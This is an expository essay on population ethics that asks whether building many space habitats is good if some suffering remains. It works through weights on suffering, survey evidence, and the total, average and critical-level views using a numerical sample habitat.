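# Whether expanding human civilisation is worthwhile if suffering remains, and whether suffering can be eliminated

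## What the question is and what is needed to answer it

For half a century, philosophers, physicists and space advocates have argued over whether human civilisation should grow far beyond its present size. In this debate, expansion means a large and lasting increase in the number of people and of the places where they live, mainly by settling space. The new places would be habitats, or self-sustaining settlements on other planets or in open space. Suppose a habitat has 1,000,000 inhabitants, of whom 999,900 have good lives and 100 suffer so badly that their lives are not worth living. Would it be good to build a thousand habitats like it?

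People may disagree about the answer because they disagree about whether the good lives would justify expansion even if nobody reduced the suffering, which is a question of value, or about whether people can end suffering at all, which is a question of fact. Someone who thinks that 999,900 good lives easily make up for 100 terrible ones will favour building even if suffering is permanent, while someone who thinks that nothing could make up for those 100 lives will want to know whether there is a cure before anyone builds. Even a cure might not make expansion worthwhile. On some views a new happy life adds no value to the world, so a thousand habitats without any suffering would be neither good nor bad. A cure could also exist without reaching everyone who needs it.

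### The case for expansion

The best-known argument for expansion comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If settlers could support ten billion people around an average star, the supercluster would hold about 10²³ people at a time, and about 10¹⁴ possible lives would be lost with each second of delay in settling it. For minds running on computers powered by the stars, Bostrom estimated a far larger loss, about 10³⁸ lives per century of delay.

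Bostrom concluded that avoiding extinction matters more than expanding quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of some decades loses a tiny fraction of the potential value, while extinction loses nearly all of it. He estimated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

The argument depends on the lives being worth living, and Bostrom assumed that they would be. If copies of the sample habitat filled the supercluster instead, 10¹⁹ people would live in misery at any one time, more than a billion times the number of people alive today. Happy people would still outnumber them 9,999 to 1, as in a single habitat.

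The idea of building habitats in open space is older than Bostrom's paper. The Princeton physicist O'Neill (1974) argued in *The Colonization of Space* that a fixation on planets had misled nearly everyone who had thought about the problem. He proposed pairs of large cylinders that would spin so that people on the inner surface felt their normal weight. Strips of land would alternate with strips of window, and mirrors would open and close to make day and night. Crops would grow in separate cylinders with climates suited to them. The material would come from the Moon and later from the asteroids, which by O'Neill's calculation held enough for a population 20,000 times that of 1974.

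A pair of O'Neill's third model habitats, each ten kilometres long and one kilometre in radius, would house between 200,000 and two million people, so the sample habitat is a middling example of the type. Curreri's *Optimized O'Neill/Glaser Model for Human Population of Space* summarises later NASA studies, which found that habitats for up to about four million people were technically possible. O'Neill thought that the first model, for 10,000 people, could be ready by 1988 and the third by 2002, but no such city exists, as Space.com recounted in *How one scientist's wide-eyed dream of giant space cities was crushed*.

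O'Neill expected the colonies to raise living standards everywhere and hoped, with some hesitation, that they would make wars over territory rarer. Those gains could remove much misery, but it is less clear how they would help a settler with an untreatable illness or a cruel family.

Writers such as Phil Torres, Brian Tomasik, Daniel Deudney and Marko Kovic brought suffering into the debate as an objection in its own right, warning that settling space could create astronomical amounts of it. A suffering catastrophe is suffering on a scale far beyond anything in Earth's history, and an s-risk is the risk of such a catastrophe.

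Defenders of a long human future have replied on both questions. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) considered pessimists who are so saddened by the suffering in most people's lives that they would not mind if humanity died out. He found this view fairly plausible for earlier centuries but thought that later generations would be able to prevent most human suffering. This is an empirical claim, and it allows that some suffering would remain.

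One can oppose expansion without accepting negative utilitarianism, the family of views on which one should minimise suffering, either solely or before promoting happiness. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *The nutshell kings* (2022), objected that the warnings against expansion rest on such views and that few moral philosophers hold them. But in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, Gottlieb (2023) makes the expected value of the future depend on the weight one gives to suffering and the ratio of future happiness to future suffering. Someone who gives suffering no extra weight would still have to oppose expansion if they expected more suffering than happiness.

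### Suffering, welfare and the zero level

Suffering is experience that is bad for the one who has it. Pain is one cause of suffering, but each can occur without the other. *Associations of suffering with facets of health and well-being among working adults* reports a finding by Body and colleagues that nearly a fifth of emergency patients with a high level of self-reported pain said they were not suffering. One explanation is that a person suffers only while wishing the experience would stop.

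Suffering can also have no bodily cause. *The dual structure of 'total pain'* (Fajardo-Chica, 2026) describes how palliative care came to see addressing feelings of abandonment, isolation and loss of meaning as part of its job. The paper distinguishes three families of theory. Objective theories equate suffering with the absence of flourishing, feeling-based theories with aversive sensation, and value-based theories with distress at threats to what a person cares about. The choice between them affects what a remedy would have to do. A perfect painkiller given to every settler would relieve a great deal of suffering on a feeling-based theory but much less on a value-based one, because a bereaved settler would still have lost someone they cared about.

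A welfare level measures how well a whole life goes for the one who lives it. Zero, or neutral welfare, is the line between lives worth living and lives not worth living. *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* defines neutral welfare more exactly. A component of a life is neutral if the life would go equally well for the person without it. Hedonists, who think that only pleasure and pain matter to welfare, would typically give the example of an experience that is neither pleasant nor painful. A whole life has neutral welfare if it is exactly as good for the person as a neutral component. Lives better than this have positive welfare, and lives worse than this have negative welfare.

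Welfarism is the view that the value of an outcome depends only on the welfare of those who live in it. An argument about expansion does not need this strong claim. Gottlieb requires only that welfare be one central value, which people can compare across outcomes while holding other values fixed.

A population axiology is a rule for ranking outcomes that differ in who exists and how many people exist. Greaves stresses in *Population axiology* that these outcomes are whole histories, so the rule counts everyone who ever lives. Some axiologies rank histories by total welfare, some by average welfare, and others by more complex rules.

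### Why expansion is an unusual kind of choice

Most moral thinking assumes that the same people will exist whatever anyone decides. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) shows how often this is false and divides choices between two acts into three kinds. In a Same People Choice, all and only the same people would ever live in both outcomes. In a Same Number Choice, some of the people would differ but the number of people would be equal. In a Different Number Choice, the number would differ as well.

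A child conceived a month earlier or later would have been a different child, so any policy that affects when couples meet and have children affects which people are born. Parfit thought it plausible that, three centuries after a community chose one policy over another, it would contain nobody who would have been born under the alternative. He asked readers how many of them would exist if there had never been railways or motor cars.

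Decisions about habitats can be of all three kinds. Whether to treat a sick settler is roughly a Same People Choice. Whether to put a habitat of one million people near the Moon or near Mars is a Same Number Choice, since a different million would be born in each place. Whether to build a thousand habitats or none is a Different Number Choice, because a billion people would live only if the habitats were built. Gottlieb also classes space settlement as a Different Number Choice and compares it to the first transcontinental railroad, on a larger scale. This classification holds only if the settlers and their descendants are additional people. O'Neill also imagined mass emigration to relieve a crowded Earth, and to the extent that habitats house people who would have lived anyway, the number of people stays the same.

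Parfit offered a principle for Same Number Choices that many people find easy to accept: it is worse if the people who live have a lower quality of life than those who would have lived instead. This principle can rank two habitats of equal size. A habitat with 100 miserable inhabitants is worse than one with 100 well-off inhabitants, even if the two have no inhabitants in common. But the principle does not settle whether either habitat is better than empty space.

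The everyday test of whether anyone is worse off does not help much. The philosopher John Broome argued that never existing cannot be worse for a person, because there would be no person for it to be worse for. Parfit thought one could defensibly claim or deny that causing someone to exist can benefit that person.

### Worse outcomes and wrong acts

The claim that one outcome is worse than another does not by itself imply that bringing it about would be wrong. Parfit separated telic principles, which concern how good outcomes are, from deontic principles, which concern which acts are wrong. Suppose that a rich society chooses a risky energy policy for a slightly higher standard of living, and that five centuries later leaking waste kills tens of thousands of people who would never have been born under the safer policy. David Boonin, one of the philosophers Parfit answers, thinks that this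 society makes things go much worse but does nothing wrong, because its choice is worse for no one. Boonin concedes that this is hard to believe. Parfit rejects it, and holds that making things go much worse is wrong whenever some alternative would be worse for no one and has no other moral flaw.

A ranking of outcomes is an input to the decision about expansion, and for most moral theories an important one, but it does not amount to a duty to build or a prohibition on building. Suppose a thousand habitats would make the world better. Humanity might still be free to decline, just as, on Greaves's account, a couple may have no duty to have a child even if the child's happy life would make the world better. Now suppose the builders know that 100,000 of the billion inhabitants will have lives not worth living. Some moral theories contain side-constraints, which are limits on what one may do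 even for the sake of a better outcome, and such a theory might forbid the project however happy everyone else would be.

### The sample habitat in figures

We can turn the opening example into a sum by assigning a welfare level of +50 to each of the 999,900 fortunate inhabitants and −1,000 to each of the 100 unfortunate ones. A life at −1,000 is twenty times as far below zero as a life at +50 is above it. Units of welfare above zero are units of happiness, those below zero are units of suffering, and for now a unit of each counts equally.

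| | One habitat | A thousand habitats |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| Units of happiness | 49,995,000 | 49,995,000,000 |
| Units of suffering | 100,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Happiness minus suffering | 49,895,000 | 49,895,000,000 |
| Ratio of happiness to suffering | about 500 to 1 | about 500 to 1 |
| Average welfare | 49.895 | 49.895 |

Building more habitats multiplies every total but leaves the ratio and the average unchanged. People who care about totals can therefore judge the same thousand habitats quite differently from people who care about averages or proportions.

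The sums rest on the assumptions that the million inhabitants are everyone who ever lives in the habitat, that they are all human, that their existence makes nobody on Earth better or worse off, and that there are no animals or artificial minds whose welfare would need counting.

The assumption that most favours the habitat is that each life counts as a single net figure. A life at +50 might contain 60 units of good experience and 10 of bad. If all the fortunate lives were like that, the habitat would contain about 10.1 million units of suffering against 60 million of happiness. The ratio of happiness to suffering would fall from 500 to 1 to about 6 to 1, although the average would stay the same. Counting by whole lives assumes that good times can make up for bad times within one life. Parfit discussed the alternative of using a person's state at a particular time as the unit, and thought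 that both this view and its denial were defensible.

The numbers in this example are invented, including the −1,000 for the worst lives and the one miserable person in 10,000. Parfit assumed that comparisons between lives could only ever be rough, so the decimals in the average come from the arithmetic and don't imply that real lives can be measured so precisely. The example can show how much a verdict depends on a given figure. If the worst lives were at −10,000, for instance, the ratio would be about 50 to 1.

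### The order of the judgement

Reaching a verdict on the thousand habitats takes seven steps. Steps 1 to 3 concern values, steps 4 to 6 largely concern facts, and step 7 depends on the results of all the others.

1. Settle the weight of suffering, meaning how many units of happiness it takes to make up for one unit of suffering.
2. Choose a population axiology, and so decide what another million people add to the value of the world, if they add anything.
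3. Decide whether any amount of happiness elsewhere can outweigh the lives of the 100 worst off.
4. Estimate the expected ratio, the amount of happiness per unit of suffering that a real expanded civilisation would be likely to contain.
5. Find out how far people could remove suffering, from human lives (the aim of proposals such as David Pearce's abolitionist project, which relies on biotechnology) and then from the lives of animals and any artificial minds that can suffer.
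6. Ask whether a remedy that works in one habitat would last in a thousand separate ones, each with its own government and a long way from its neighbours.
7. Compare expansion with the alternatives, among them staying on Earth and postponing expansion until there is less suffering to export.

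## Choosing how much suffering weighs against happiness

The calculations for the sample habitat assumed a suffering weight of 1, so one unit of happiness made up for one unit of suffering. Philosophers have defended much higher weights, and some think no amount of happiness would be enough.

### From equal weight to no weight for happiness

Classical utilitarians think the best outcome is the one with the greatest total of happiness minus suffering, so they give suffering a weight of 1. The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, a recent defender of this view, uses as his unit the smallest change in the pleasantness of an experience that a person can notice. He counts a unit of displeasure as much as a unit of pleasure.

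Other philosophers think that suffering counts for more than happiness, but that enough happiness can still make up for it. Toby Ord calls this weak negative utilitarianism in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), which sorts negative utilitarian views by how strongly each prioritises relieving suffering over promoting happiness. Jamie Mayerfeld defended a finite extra weight in *Suffering and Moral Responsibility* (1999), writing that "suffering is more bad than happiness is good". Mayerfeld thinks people can judge by intuition when suffering and happiness are about equally great, so the extra weight is a moral claim that the suffering matters more even then. Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist defended a utilitarian version in 1995. Non-utilitarians can also hold the view, believing that the obligation to relieve suffering is stronger than the obligation to promote happiness and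 that rights and equality matter too.

On the strictest view, which Ord calls absolute negative utilitarianism, only suffering counts. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad has argued for something close to it. The 999,900 good lives in the sample habitat would then add nothing, and its value would be −100,000. Lexical negative utilitarianism is slightly milder, because happiness can break a tie between two outcomes with equal suffering, but preventing any suffering at all takes precedence over any amount of happiness. (A further view, on which only the worst suffering is beyond outweighing, needs a separate test.)

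Advocates of these views often cite Karl Popper. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he denied that suffering and happiness are morally symmetrical, wrote that "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure", and argued for minimising avoidable suffering for all rather than maximising happiness. R. N. Smart coined the term "negative utilitarianism" in a 1958 reply to Popper. Ord interprets Popper's principle as a rule of thumb for public policy. Magnus Vinding disputes this in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* (2022), noting that Popper also called the fight against suffering a duty. Ord and Vinding agree that Popper was not a utilitarian.

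Ord wrote that, to his knowledge, no mainstream philosopher had ever supported negative utilitarianism. In a reply, the philosopher Simon Knutsson (2016) listed several who had supported it or something like it, including Arrhenius and Bykvist, J. W. N. Watkins, Clark Wolf and Thomas Metzinger. Part of the disagreement is about the label. Knutsson thinks that most philosophers who reject "negative utilitarianism" have the strict view in mind, and that giving suffering modest extra weight may be quite popular.

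A classical utilitarian can also put suffering first in practice, reasoning that relieving misery usually does more good than making comfortable people happier. Ord finds this perfectly reasonable. It is a reason to spend a habitat's budget on its 100 worst-off inhabitants, but the weight on suffering stays at 1, so equal amounts of suffering and happiness still count equally.

### Comparing the weight with the expected ratio

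In *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, the researcher David Althaus compares the weight a person gives suffering relative to happiness (the N-ratio) with the expected ratio of good to bad in the future (the E-ratio). If the E-ratio is higher, the person should expect the future to be good on balance and has more reason to prevent extinction. If the N-ratio is higher, they have more reason to prevent suffering catastrophes or improve the future in other ways.

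Althaus suggests a thought experiment to find out how much weight someone gives suffering relative to happiness. The person could create a world in which X people live in a utopia free of involuntary suffering, where everyone is extremely kind, intelligent and compassionate, while 100 other people are in extreme suffering. What is the smallest X for which the person would want to create this world?

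The sample habitat is a case of this question in which X is 999,900. Its welfare levels can also be used to convert any answer into a weight on suffering. The 100 miserable people have 100,000 units of suffering in total and each fortunate person has 50 units of happiness, so the weight is 50X ÷ 100,000, or X ÷ 2,000.

| Weight of suffering | Smallest acceptable X | Value of one habitat | Value of a thousand habitats |
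|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 49,895,000 | 49,895,000,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 48,995,000 | 48,995,000,000 |
| 100 | 200,000 | 39,995,000 | 39,995,000,000 |
| 500 | 1,000,000 | −5,000 | −5,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,000,000 | −50,005,000 | −50,005,000,000 |
| Happiness does not count | none | −100,000 | −100,000,000 |

The verdict changes from good to bad at a weight of 499.95 on suffering, whether there is one habitat or a thousand, because the ratio of happiness to suffering is the same. The number of habitats makes no difference under any constant weight, but it can matter on views where happiness adds less and less value as the total grows.

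A weight of 500 is very high. Althaus uses 100 as an example of a high weight, and at 100 the habitat keeps four-fifths of its surplus. But if the weight applies to experiences instead of whole lives, and each fortunate life has the earlier mix of 60 good units and 10 bad, the tipping point falls to about 6. About 99 per cent of the habitat's suffering would then occur in the fortunate lives. Someone with a weight of 10 would therefore approve of the habitat when counting whole lives but reject it when counting experiences.

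Althaus warns against treating the weight as one fixed number. He imagines a woman who would want many years of a flourishing life in return for one minute of torture, but only an hour in return for a week of depression. People may also answer differently depending on whether the question is about preserving a world or creating one, and whether the trade-offs are within one life or between people. Althaus thinks there are probably no objective units of happiness and suffering, so a number means little without a description of the goods and bads being compared.

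### Reasons for giving suffering extra weight

Popper's main reason was urgency. He thought that a person in agony appeals for help, while a person who is doing well makes no similar appeal to become happier. Most people probably find this intuitive, but Ord points out that the two cases differ in two ways. The person in agony is worse off, and helping them removes something bad instead of adding something good. To separate these differences, Ord suggests choosing between sparing a very fortunate person some minor suffering and giving some happiness to a person whose life is wretched. Anyone who would rather help the wretched person cares at least partly about the worst off. Prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, can account for that concern without giving suffering a special weight.

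Urgency is also a clearer guide after expansion than before it. Once the 100 miserable settlers exist, their appeal for help is a strong reason to treat them before paying for anyone's pleasures. Before the habitat exists, nobody is appealing for help, and the builders have to decide whether to create a settlement where 100 people will. Someone moved by urgency may well refuse to build it, but the refusal could come from the belief that adding happy people has no value, which is a claim about population ethics rather than about how much suffering weighs against happiness.

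Another reason is that happiness may be only the end of a lack. In Buddhist and Epicurean thought, someone untroubled who wants nothing is already as well off as anyone can be. If that is right, no life could go above zero, and the +50 in the sample habitat would be a mistake. Ord's counterexample is a blissful utopia whose inhabitants stand to lose almost all their joy, keeping only mild pleasures such as muzak and potatoes. On the absolute view this loss would not matter, because nobody would suffer, and Ord thinks one would have to be crazy to accept that. Vinding answers that the example gets much of its force from words such as "threat" and from starting with people who are already blissful. He thinks it is far from clear that, if no world existed yet, it would be wrong to create perfectly untroubled people instead of blissful ones.

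Vinding is right that the starting point can distort judgement, and many pleasures do relieve cravings, as food does for the hungry. But the theory has to cover every pleasure. A contented person who overhears beautiful music does not seem to have been lacking anything, yet their day seems to go better.

Finally, the worst experiences seem to be more intense than the best ones. Few people would accept an hour of torture in exchange for an hour of the greatest joy they have known. This may be the most persuasive reason to give suffering extra weight, but the welfare scale is already supposed to measure how bad torture is for the person who undergoes it.

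### Ord's objections and the replies

Ord argues that giving suffering a finite extra weight may not make sense. Saying that suffering matters ten times as much as happiness requires a common scale for the two. If that scale measures moral importance, a unit of each matters equally by definition, so the extra weight disappears. Ord concludes that the scale has to measure how much an experience contributes to a person's own welfare, which he thinks leads to a worse problem.

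Knutsson replies that classical utilitarians need a common scale just as much, since "equal weight" is also a claim about matching units. Vinding proposes felt intensity as the scale, but cautions that the intensity of happiness and suffering may not be comparable. In a short video, a commentator called Benthamite suggests defining one unit of happiness as the happiest brain that can be built from a certain number of particles, and defining a unit of suffering in the same way with the same number of particles. This would supply a unit, but someone who then gave the suffering brain more weight might only be saying that it feels more intensely.

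Ord considers his worse-for-everyone argument the strongest. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness, with both measured by their effect on each person's own welfare. The exchange is good for all of them, but it makes the world worse if suffering has a weight above 2. Likewise, in the sample habitat, a life with 60 units of good experience and 10 of bad goes well for the person living it but counts as −40 for the world at a weight of 10.

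Ord supports the argument with everyday cases, such as working out at the gym or sprinting for a bus to reach the theatre on time. Knutsson doubts that a healthy person suffers in these cases, and adds that exercise prevents worse suffering later. His own example of trading suffering only for more happiness is a person who lets a medical company make them ill for a short time and spends the fee on champagne instead of a decent sparkling wine. Knutsson thinks it reasonable to call that trade unwise. These replies answer the gym and bus examples, but not the general case, in which the exchange is good for everyone by stipulation.

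Knutsson offers two ways to avoid the problem in the general case. One is to say that suffering also counts for more in a person's own welfare, so the exchange was never good for anyone. Welfare levels would then include the extra weight, and the fortunate settlers would no longer be at +50. The other is to deny that anything is good or bad for individuals, which would leave the sample habitat with no welfare levels to add up.

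A third option is to apply the weight only to whole lives that fall below zero. Exchanges that improve a life would then never make the world worse. But the difficulty returns when people take risks. Suppose a million people whose lives would otherwise be at zero could move into the sample habitat, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being among the miserable. Each would have an expected welfare of 49.895, but at a weight of 1,000 the move would make the world much worse. Defenders of the high weight could reply, as Vinding does about similar bargains, that people might sensibly refuse to risk extreme suffering whatever the expected gain.

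Many negative utilitarians believe that the average human life has negative value. Ord also objects that, if this were true, it would be good, other things being equal, if one's mother died, and the best health system would be the one that saved the fewest lives. Knutsson answers that such a death would at most be less bad than the alternative, and that it could still be bad for the person if unfinished projects and thwarted wishes count. He also doubts that copying North Korea's health care would reduce suffering. If suffering is given a finite weight against happiness, the objection applies only when that weight is higher than the ratio of good to bad in an ordinary life. For the fortunate settlers, this ratio is 6.

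### What people say when asked

Althaus later worked with psychologists and a philosopher to test how ordinary people weigh happiness against suffering. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) recruited American adults online and asked them to imagine a world of 1,000 people, some happy and some unhappy. Participants were asked what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that this world existed than that it didn't.

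In the first experiment, with 474 participants, the happy people felt as if they were falling in love and the unhappy people as if they were being tortured. The second experiment had 356 participants and used a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the greatest bliss), with −1 and +1 as very mild states. In the third, with 278 participants, the researchers stated that the happiness and suffering were equally intense, so that the people experiencing them would consider an hour of each neutral overall. The last column below assumes that "mild" means 1 and "extreme" means 100.

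| Happy and unhappy states | Average share of happy people required | Share required at a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Falling in love, torture | 76% | 50% if equally intense |
| Extreme happiness, extreme suffering | 72% | 50% |
| Mild happiness, mild suffering | 65% | 50% |
| Mild happiness, extreme suffering | 82% | 99% |
| Extreme happiness, mild suffering | 62% | 1% |
| Mild and explicitly equal | 62% | 50% |

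Caviola and colleagues concluded that people on average consider suffering somewhat worse than equally intense happiness is good. They estimated that people want about three times as much happiness as suffering in the first experiment and about 1.5 times as much in the third. Both figures are far below 500, so a person who held either would approve of the sample habitat. But participants disagreed a good deal. In the third experiment the most common answer was 51 per cent, which is what a classical utilitarian would say.

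The two rows that mix mild and extreme states are a reason not to read the answers as exchange rates. Participants wanted 82 per cent of people to be mildly happy to offset extreme suffering in the other 18 per cent, which implies a weight of about 0.05. They wanted 62 per cent to be extremely happy to offset mild suffering in the rest, which implies a weight of about 160. No single weight produces both answers. It seems more likely that participants had a rough sense that a good world needs a clear majority of happy people, and adjusted the required share a little for intensity.

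Other experiments in the series gave different results. When 157 participants considered adding one person to a world of a million people who were neither happy nor unhappy, they judged that an extremely happy person would improve the world about as much as an extremely unhappy person would worsen it. A follow-up with 369 people also found no difference between the two effects. This suggests that most people would reject the idea that an untroubled life is as good as life can be. In another experiment, 789 participants compared civilisations that differed tenfold in size. They preferred the smaller of two unhappy civilisations more strongly than they preferred the larger of two happy ones. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* takes this as public support for putting the prevention of very bad futures first.

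The economist Stijn Bruers suspects that the way the question was asked produced the asymmetry. In *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"* (2025), he rated the research highly but noted that some of its results seem to contradict each other. He suggested also asking what share of unhappy people would make a world bad overall. If participants wanted a clear majority of unhappy people before calling a world bad, they would be weighing happiness and suffering equally and would only be reluctant to call a world either good or bad. David Reinstein of The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published this suggestion with comments from a second, anonymous evaluator, who objected that an average of conflicting moral positions may not match anyone's position. Reinstein also searched for later studies of the question and found none.

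*Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* (Contestabile, 2022) nevertheless applies the asymmetry in these results to the life evaluations in the World Happiness Report, and the global total turns negative. This assumes that the survey answers give a stable weight, which the mixed cases make hard to believe.

People demand much more happiness to offset suffering when they have to cause the suffering themselves. Caviola and colleagues describe a pilot study in which Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman asked 14 people to imagine a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. All 14 refused to press it. None would have pressed it for less than 800 minutes of pleasure, which is above the tipping point for the habitat. When the pleasure went to many people for a minute each, 13 of the 14 said that no number of people would be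 enough. The sample is very small, and part of the refusal may come from a reluctance to harm someone, which is a judgement about acts and not about how good the outcome is. Building a habitat is also an act, so this reluctance may be relevant to the builders even if it is weak evidence about how much suffering weighs against happiness.

### Counting intensity twice

Suppose a planner thinks a life of constant agony is far worse than a good life is good, so she scores the worst lives at −1,000 and the good ones at +50, a ratio of 20 to 1. When someone asks what weight she gives suffering, she thinks of the agony again and answers 500. One miserable life now counts as much as 10,000 happy ones, and the habitat comes out slightly bad only because she has counted the agony twice. If the ratio of 20 to 1 already expressed everything she believed, the habitat would be worth 49,895,000. If she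 meant that one miserable life is as bad as 500 happy lives are good, it would still be worth 47,495,000.

The mistake is easy to make because it may be impossible to judge how large a suffering is without also judging how much it matters. Knutsson (2016), in *What Is the Difference Between Weak Negative and Non-Negative Ethical Views?*, imagines one person who thinks the joy of a researcher making a discovery after a lifetime's work is as great as the misery of a depressed person about to commit suicide. Another replies that only a heroin rush, or a happiness no human has ever felt, could match such misery. The two might agree that equal amounts of happiness and suffering deserve equal weight and still disagree about almost every real case. Knutsson concludes that "negative" often describes a tendency to judge suffering as more severe, and that it would be inaccurate to say that people with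 this tendency give suffering extra weight.

Suffering can have a separate weight if the scale measures only how an experience feels to the person having it, as in the third survey experiment, where an hour of happiness exactly cancelled an hour of suffering for the people concerned. The reason for the extra weight must then be something other than how terrible the suffering feels, such as its urgency or a priority for the worst off.

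For the habitat, it is simpler to leave units out and ask how many lives at +50 would make up for one life like those of the 100. The sample habitat has 9,999 lives at +50 for each of the 100. The welfare scale accounts for a factor of 20, so the weight would have to be about 500 for the happiness and suffering to balance, but any two factors with the same product give the same verdict. Someone who answers 1,000 should think the habitat good, and someone who answers 100,000 should think it bad. Neither has to settle how much of the number is intensity and how much is moral weight.

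## Deciding what extra people and extra habitats add

Someone who has decided how much weight to give suffering must still decide what another million people add to the value of the world. Population axiologies use different formulas to calculate this. In the table below, N is the number of people who ever live and Q is their average welfare. Suffering has a weight of 1, and for now we assume that the habitats contain everyone who ever lives.

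| View | Value of an outcome | One habitat | A thousand habitats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | N × Q | 49,895,000 | 49,895,000,000 |
| Average | Q | 49.895 | 49.895 |
| Critical-level, with a level of 10 | N × (Q − 10) | 39,895,000 | 39,895,000,000 |
| Critical-level, with a level of 60 | N × (Q − 60) | −10,105,000 | −10,105,000,000 |
| Asymmetry about new lives | sum of the welfare levels below zero | −100,000 | −100,000,000 |

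The rows use different scales, so the average view's 49.895 is not worse than the total view's 49,895,000. In each row, it matters whether the figure is above zero and whether it changes with the number of habitats.

### The total view and the Repugnant Conclusion

The total view rests on the idea that if a life worth living is good, more such lives are better. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023), in *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, point out that on this view extra welfare counts the same whether it goes to existing people or new ones. Curing all 100 miserable people in a habitat, which raises them to +50 like everyone else, adds 105,000 units. Building another habitat adds 49,895,000 units, about as much as curing the miserable people in 475 habitats. A planner who holds the total view would therefore pay for the cure first only if it cost less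 than about 1/475 as much as a new habitat.

The best-known objection to the total view is Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. The view implies that for any world full of happy people, some larger world would be better, even though everyone in it has a life barely worth living. Habitat designers could face a mild version of this choice. If the same resources could support ten million people at +6 instead of the sample population, the total would rise from 49,895,000 to 60,000,000, and the total view would rank the crowded habitat higher.

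Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, accepts the conclusion and offers a proof of it, using three worlds:

- World A has one million people at a welfare level of 100.
- World A+ has the same million people at 101, plus 99 million new people at 1.
- World Z has the same 100 million people as A+, all at 3.

Huemer argues that A+ is better than A because everyone in A gains and the newcomers have lives worth living. He considers Z better than A+ because the same people have higher total welfare (300 million against 200 million), higher average welfare (3 against 2) and equal shares. If both claims hold, Z is better than A. The same argument works with other numbers, so each person's welfare in Z can be as close to zero as one likes.

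Opponents usually attack the step from A to A+. Huemer replies that everyone who would exist in either world has a selfish reason to prefer A+, since the original million gain a unit and the newcomers would rather live at 1 than not live at all. He also gives reasons to distrust the feeling that Z is worse. People tend to imagine living in each world and pick the one they would enjoy more. They cannot picture the difference between a million and a billion, and they underestimate how much many small amounts add up to. A sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick would be about 18 million miles thick if it could be folded in half fifty times, but most people guess less than a hundred feet. It is also hard to tell by imagining a dull life whether it is slightly above or slightly below zero.

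These are good reasons to give the intuition less weight, and many specialists have stopped treating it as decisive. *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) argues that a theory need not avoid the conclusion to be adequate. Its 29 signatories, including Ord, Greaves, Broome and Tännsjö, agree on this but disagree about whether the conclusion is true.

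However, Huemer's proof does not directly cover the sample habitat, because it begins by adding only people whose lives are worth living, and 100 people in each habitat have lives not worth living. The case for the habitat needs a stronger principle, that a world with higher total well-being is always better, which Huemer thinks the proof also suggests.

The stronger principle leads to what Gustaf Arrhenius named the Very Repugnant Conclusion, that enough lives barely worth living can make up for any number of terrible ones. A perfect habitat with a million people at +50 and nobody suffering has a total of 50,000,000. A habitat of the same size with the usual 100 people at −1,000 and everyone else at +1 has a total of 899,900, so 56 of them have a total of 50,394,400. On the total view, building those 56 habitats, with 5,600 people in misery and nobody doing well, is better than building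 the perfect one. In *The Saturation View* (2026), MacAskill gives a cosmic version, in which a billion billion galaxies of extreme suffering are part of a good outcome because there are enough lives barely worth living elsewhere.

Huemer's warnings about large numbers still apply to the 56 million mediocre lives, but they do much less to explain away the horror at the 5,600 terrible ones, which are easy to imagine as bad. A supporter of the total view can reply that every rival view has consequences at least as hard to accept.

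### The average view and the Sadistic Conclusion

On the average view, no number of extra people can make up for a fall in average welfare, so the Repugnant Conclusion does not follow. The average and total views rank outcomes the same way whenever the number of people is fixed. Curing the 100 miserable settlers raises the average from 49.895 to 50, so it counts as an improvement. Going from one habitat to a thousand does not change the average, so it is neither good nor bad.

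Deciding whether to build the first habitat is harder, because a world with nobody in it has no average welfare. Tarsney and Thomas (2020) set empty worlds aside for this reason in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*.

Few philosophers accept the average view, because it has strange implications when lives go badly. If only one person exists and is in excruciating pain, creating a million more people in very slightly less pain would raise average wellbeing and so, on this view, improve the world.

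Arrhenius's Sadistic Conclusion is that it can be better to add some people with lives not worth living than to add a larger number of people with good lives. In a world that consists of one sample habitat, adding 100 more people at −1,000 would lower the average from 49.895 to 49.79, while adding a million people at +40 would lower it to about 44.95. On the average view, it would therefore be better to add the 100 miserable people. The name is a little unfair, since adding them still makes the world worse on this view, though by less than adding a million people who are glad to be alive.

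Thomas Hurka and Yew-Kwang Ng described a compromise, the variable-value view, though Ng did not endorse it. The view multiplies average welfare by a number that rises with the size of the population but levels off, so adding people matters a great deal when there are few and hardly at all when there are many. Huemer shows that any view that gives the average some weight, however small, implies the Sadistic Conclusion, so the variable-value view implies it too.

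Both views also make the value of a new life depend on people unconnected to it. On the average view, for example, settlers deciding whether to open another habitat would need to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Parfit objected that research on ancient Egypt cannot be relevant to whether a couple should have children.

### Critical levels

On a critical-level view, the value of adding a person does not depend on the welfare of anyone else, including the ancient Egyptians. Each life adds the amount by which its welfare exceeds a fixed level, or subtracts the amount by which it falls short. If that level is positive, lives barely worth living make the world worse, so no number of them could make up for the loss of a happy population.

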